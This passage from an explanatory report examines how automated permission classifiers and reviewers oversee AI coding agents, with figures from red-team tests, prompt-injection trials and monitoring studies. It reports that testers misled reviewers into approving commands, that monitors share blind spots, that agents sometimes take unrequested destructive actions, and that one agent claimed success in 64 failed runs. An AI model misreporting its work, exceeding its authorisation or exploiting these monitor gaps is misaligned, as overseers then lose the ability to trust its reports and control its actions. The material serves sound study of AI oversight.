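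The storage agent might trigger this return to prompts while correcting access permissions, because the default rules block some grants of access and a request to tidy up doesn't clearly authorise them. After three blocks in a row, the engineer would get a prompt and could confirm that she wants the changes. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so people will often supply that information rather than prevent a disaster.

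The engineer can also add her own checkpoints. If she sets a rule that requires a prompt before permanent deletions, it applies before the classifier runs, so the classifier can't approve a deletion for her. If she only types "don't delete anything until I've looked", the classifier will block deletions, but compaction can remove her message from the record. Summer Yue believes this happened to an instruction she gave.

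### How Auto-review differs

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands. It has to ask before going beyond these limits, for example to use the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second Codex agent can answer these requests in place of the user. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no review.

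Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

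Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests, which would have taken two hours at ten seconds each. Settling three requests takes six minutes, even at two minutes each.

Unlike the classifier in auto mode, OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and can look up missing facts. This gives it more context but also exposes it to misleading text. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry also goes through review.

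In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. It approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9 per cent may be bad requests that users approved by reflex, rather than false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

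### How well does auto mode work?

Auto mode reduces interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One team at Gusto, a software company, found that the classifier had blocked at least one action in roughly 10 per cent of the team's sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier works. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session of 26 actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one block even when the agent does nothing dangerous.

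The main production evidence on harm comes from a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that auto mode cuts harm by more than half, because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though auto mode had prevented no harm.

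Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to make the classifier fail by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7 per cent isn't an estimate of what the classifier misses in normal use.

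Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions in web pages and other material could make agents do serious harm. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off. The test is more informative about Auto-review, because 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded against Codex without it and 5.83 per cent with it. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

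*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. The paper, published in April, describes a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those it should have blocked, partly because 36.8 per cent of the 253 were file edits that never reached the classifier. The miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 93 per cent.

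The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. On these cases, it was no better than guessing at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because ordinary work contains far fewer such ambiguous requests. They also tested the classifier before Anthropic strengthened it. But file edits in the working folder still skip review. Anthropic allows this because programmers can inspect and undo the edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project's files. That is reasonable for code, but a folder of business documents may have no such history. "Tidy the storage" is also the sort of request that Ji and colleagues studied, so a company that gives this job to an agent in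 auto mode should first write down which folders are off limits.

### What does a person add to the check?

The counts from Anthropic's experiment show what would happen if people and software made the same decisions about the 1,053 dangerous commands but shared the authority differently:

| Who can stop a command | Commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The tester alone | 143 |
| The classifier alone | 937 |
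| Either of them | 943 |
| The classifier flags it and the tester has the final say | 137 |

Adding the tester's judgement to the classifier's would stop only six more commands and would take a great deal of attention. If one command in 100 is dangerous and a person spends ten seconds reading each command, she will stop one dangerous command that the classifier allowed for about every 49 hours of reading.

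The last row shows the risk of letting people overrule the software. Testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked, though they didn't know it had blocked them. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but a company that asks a tired employee to confirm each block could still lose most of the protection. OpenAI reduces this risk by sending an overruled action back through review.

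A person can add more by saying what she wanted than by judging whether an action is dangerous. Anthropic examined the actions its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. One user, for example, had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting its history. The engineer knows what she meant by "tidy", so asking her "Did you want the finance folders included?" should be more useful than asking whether a command is safe.

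Some experienced users already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each step by hand when the agent can change live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves agents running overnight in auto mode but reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester experiment suggests that this review helps only if the reviewers give those few changes their full attention.

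### When most alarms are false

Harmful actions are so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches 89 per cent of the harmful ones and flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 99,990 harmless actions | 500 | 99,490 |

Only about 9 of the 509 alarms, or one in 57, are real. Catching every harmful action would barely change this, since 10 of 510 alarms would then be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

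These alarms are still a much better use of time than reading everything. If the engineer takes two minutes per alarm and always judges correctly, she spends 17 hours in total and stops about one failure every two hours. Approving all 100,000 actions at ten seconds each would take her 278 hours, and with a catch rate of 14 per cent she would stop about one failure every 200 hours.

But people tend to respond less often to alarms that are usually false. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton published experiments on how people respond to alarms of varying reliability. About 90 per cent of the participants responded to the same share of alarms as they expected to be real, so they ignored many real alarms as well as false ones. The others responded to all of the alarms or none. If one alarm in 57 was real and the engineer responded at that rate, she would investigate about nine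 of the 509. Unless she could tell at a glance which ones mattered, she would most likely miss every real failure.

This is a good reason for software to block an action first and let the agent look for another way, as both auto mode and Auto-review do. After a false alarm, the agent then usually has to make one more attempt, and the engineer loses no time. OpenAI reasoned similarly about an automated code reviewer. It accepted slightly more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass defences that are slow or noisy.

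Blocking first works less well for problems that build up over many steps, since no single action is clearly the one to stop. Someone then has to decide whether the whole run has gone wrong.

### Agents that report success after failing

Software cannot rely on an agent to report that a run has gone wrong, though asking it would be the simplest check. In *CURA*, an agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 failed runs, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one. The agent could have declared failure but never did so in a failed run.

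The agent mentioned an obstacle in only three of its 64 false claims, but the text its model produced while working often contained signs of trouble. In one failed run, the model wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and the agent still reported that it had finished. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception. A rule that calls a person when the agent reports failure would have missed all 71 failures.

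CURA itself watches for such signs from outside the agent. At each step, it compares signals such as the amount of text produced, phrases like "not working" and changes on the screen with what is normal in successful runs. It combines them into a score, S, which is higher when the step looks more like trouble, and keeps a running total, W:

W after this step = the larger of 0 and (W before it + S − 0.5)

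An ordinary step with a score of zero lowers the total by 0.5, so the total falls back after brief trouble but keeps rising if the trouble persists. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, about 17 in the main test. If every step scored 2, the total would rise by 1.5 each time and the alarm would go off at the twelfth step.

The researchers chose the threshold using successful runs, with the aim of raising a false alarm in at most 10 per cent of them. The results were:

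| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 71 | 30 (42.3%) |
| Successful | 290 | 19 (6.6%) |

About 61 per cent of these alarms were real, far more than one in 57, because a fifth of the runs failed. If only one run in 100 failed, about 6 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Alarms on whole runs are therefore better suited to difficult work, where failure is common, than to routine work.

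When CURA caught a failure, its alarm typically came 31 steps before the end of the run. For the storage agent, which takes a step every five seconds, that would be about two and a half minutes, enough time to pause the agent before it does more work. But CURA is poor at detecting failures that happen quickly and without visible difficulty. It caught 61 per cent of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22 per cent in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks. It also can't detect when an agent is smoothly carrying out a mistaken plan. People still need to check the finished work for both kinds of failure.

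In the same test, CURA caught 41 per cent of failures, while a much simpler alarm based only on the amount of text produced caught 34 per cent at a similar false alarm rate. A company with no special monitor could therefore start by looking at unusually long runs.

The researchers sent the alarms to a stronger model rather than to people. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive alarm, it called in the stronger model on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model made a new plan for every task. Up to 13 of the successes in each group could be due to luck on a second attempt. The sensitive alarm had also flagged 46 runs that originally succeeded, and eight of these failed when the researchers reran them with the same setup. Chance may explain some of these failures too, but responding to a false alarm can do damage as well as waste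 time.

### Failures that nobody flags

The most serious objection to relying on alarms is that people stop checking the actions that don't trigger one. In the OpenAI breakdown, no person examined 9,997 of the 10,000 actions before they ran. If the software wrongly lets an action through, the user may not find out until it has caused damage.

People and software can also share blind spots, as the testers and the classifier seem to have done in Anthropic's experiment. Two AI models may share even more of them. The classifier in auto mode is a Claude model, and in some sessions the same model as the agent. It works from different instructions and doesn't receive the agent's comments, which should help, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge.

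Spot checks are one response, but random ones rarely find a failure that happens only once. An engineer would do better to sample sessions in which the agent changed many files without review, because the stress test found a gap there.

Planting failures is a better way to estimate how much the monitor misses. A company can show the monitor 100 harmful commands without running them, and once someone has written the commands, the test takes almost none of the engineer's time. If the monitor catches 89, its estimated catch rate is 89%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The test covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant, so the company should add real failures as it finds them.

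A different model could also serve as a second monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 11 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, 1.2 per cent would get past both. If their misses had the high dependence that Swain and Guttmann assume for successive human checkers, 6.1 per cent would. The second monitor could nearly double the number of false alarms. A model from another company might share fewer of the first monitor's misses, but the experiments described here don't measure how many fewer.

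Giving a monitor different evidence may help more than adding another opinion on the same text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that runs a command in a sandbox, then shows a reviewing model both the command and its effects. In one case, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced a source code file with a single comment. In another, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode, which the researchers ran with a substitute classifier model, allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had requested. The reviewer that saw the effects blocked both, and the agent then completed the tasks safely.

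The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of what each command did. The reviewing model typically took about three seconds to decide, no longer than without the report. An engineer could use the same kind of report at a checkpoint. She might approve a routine-looking clean-up command without much thought, but would be more likely to stop if she saw that it would permanently delete 1,200 invoices.
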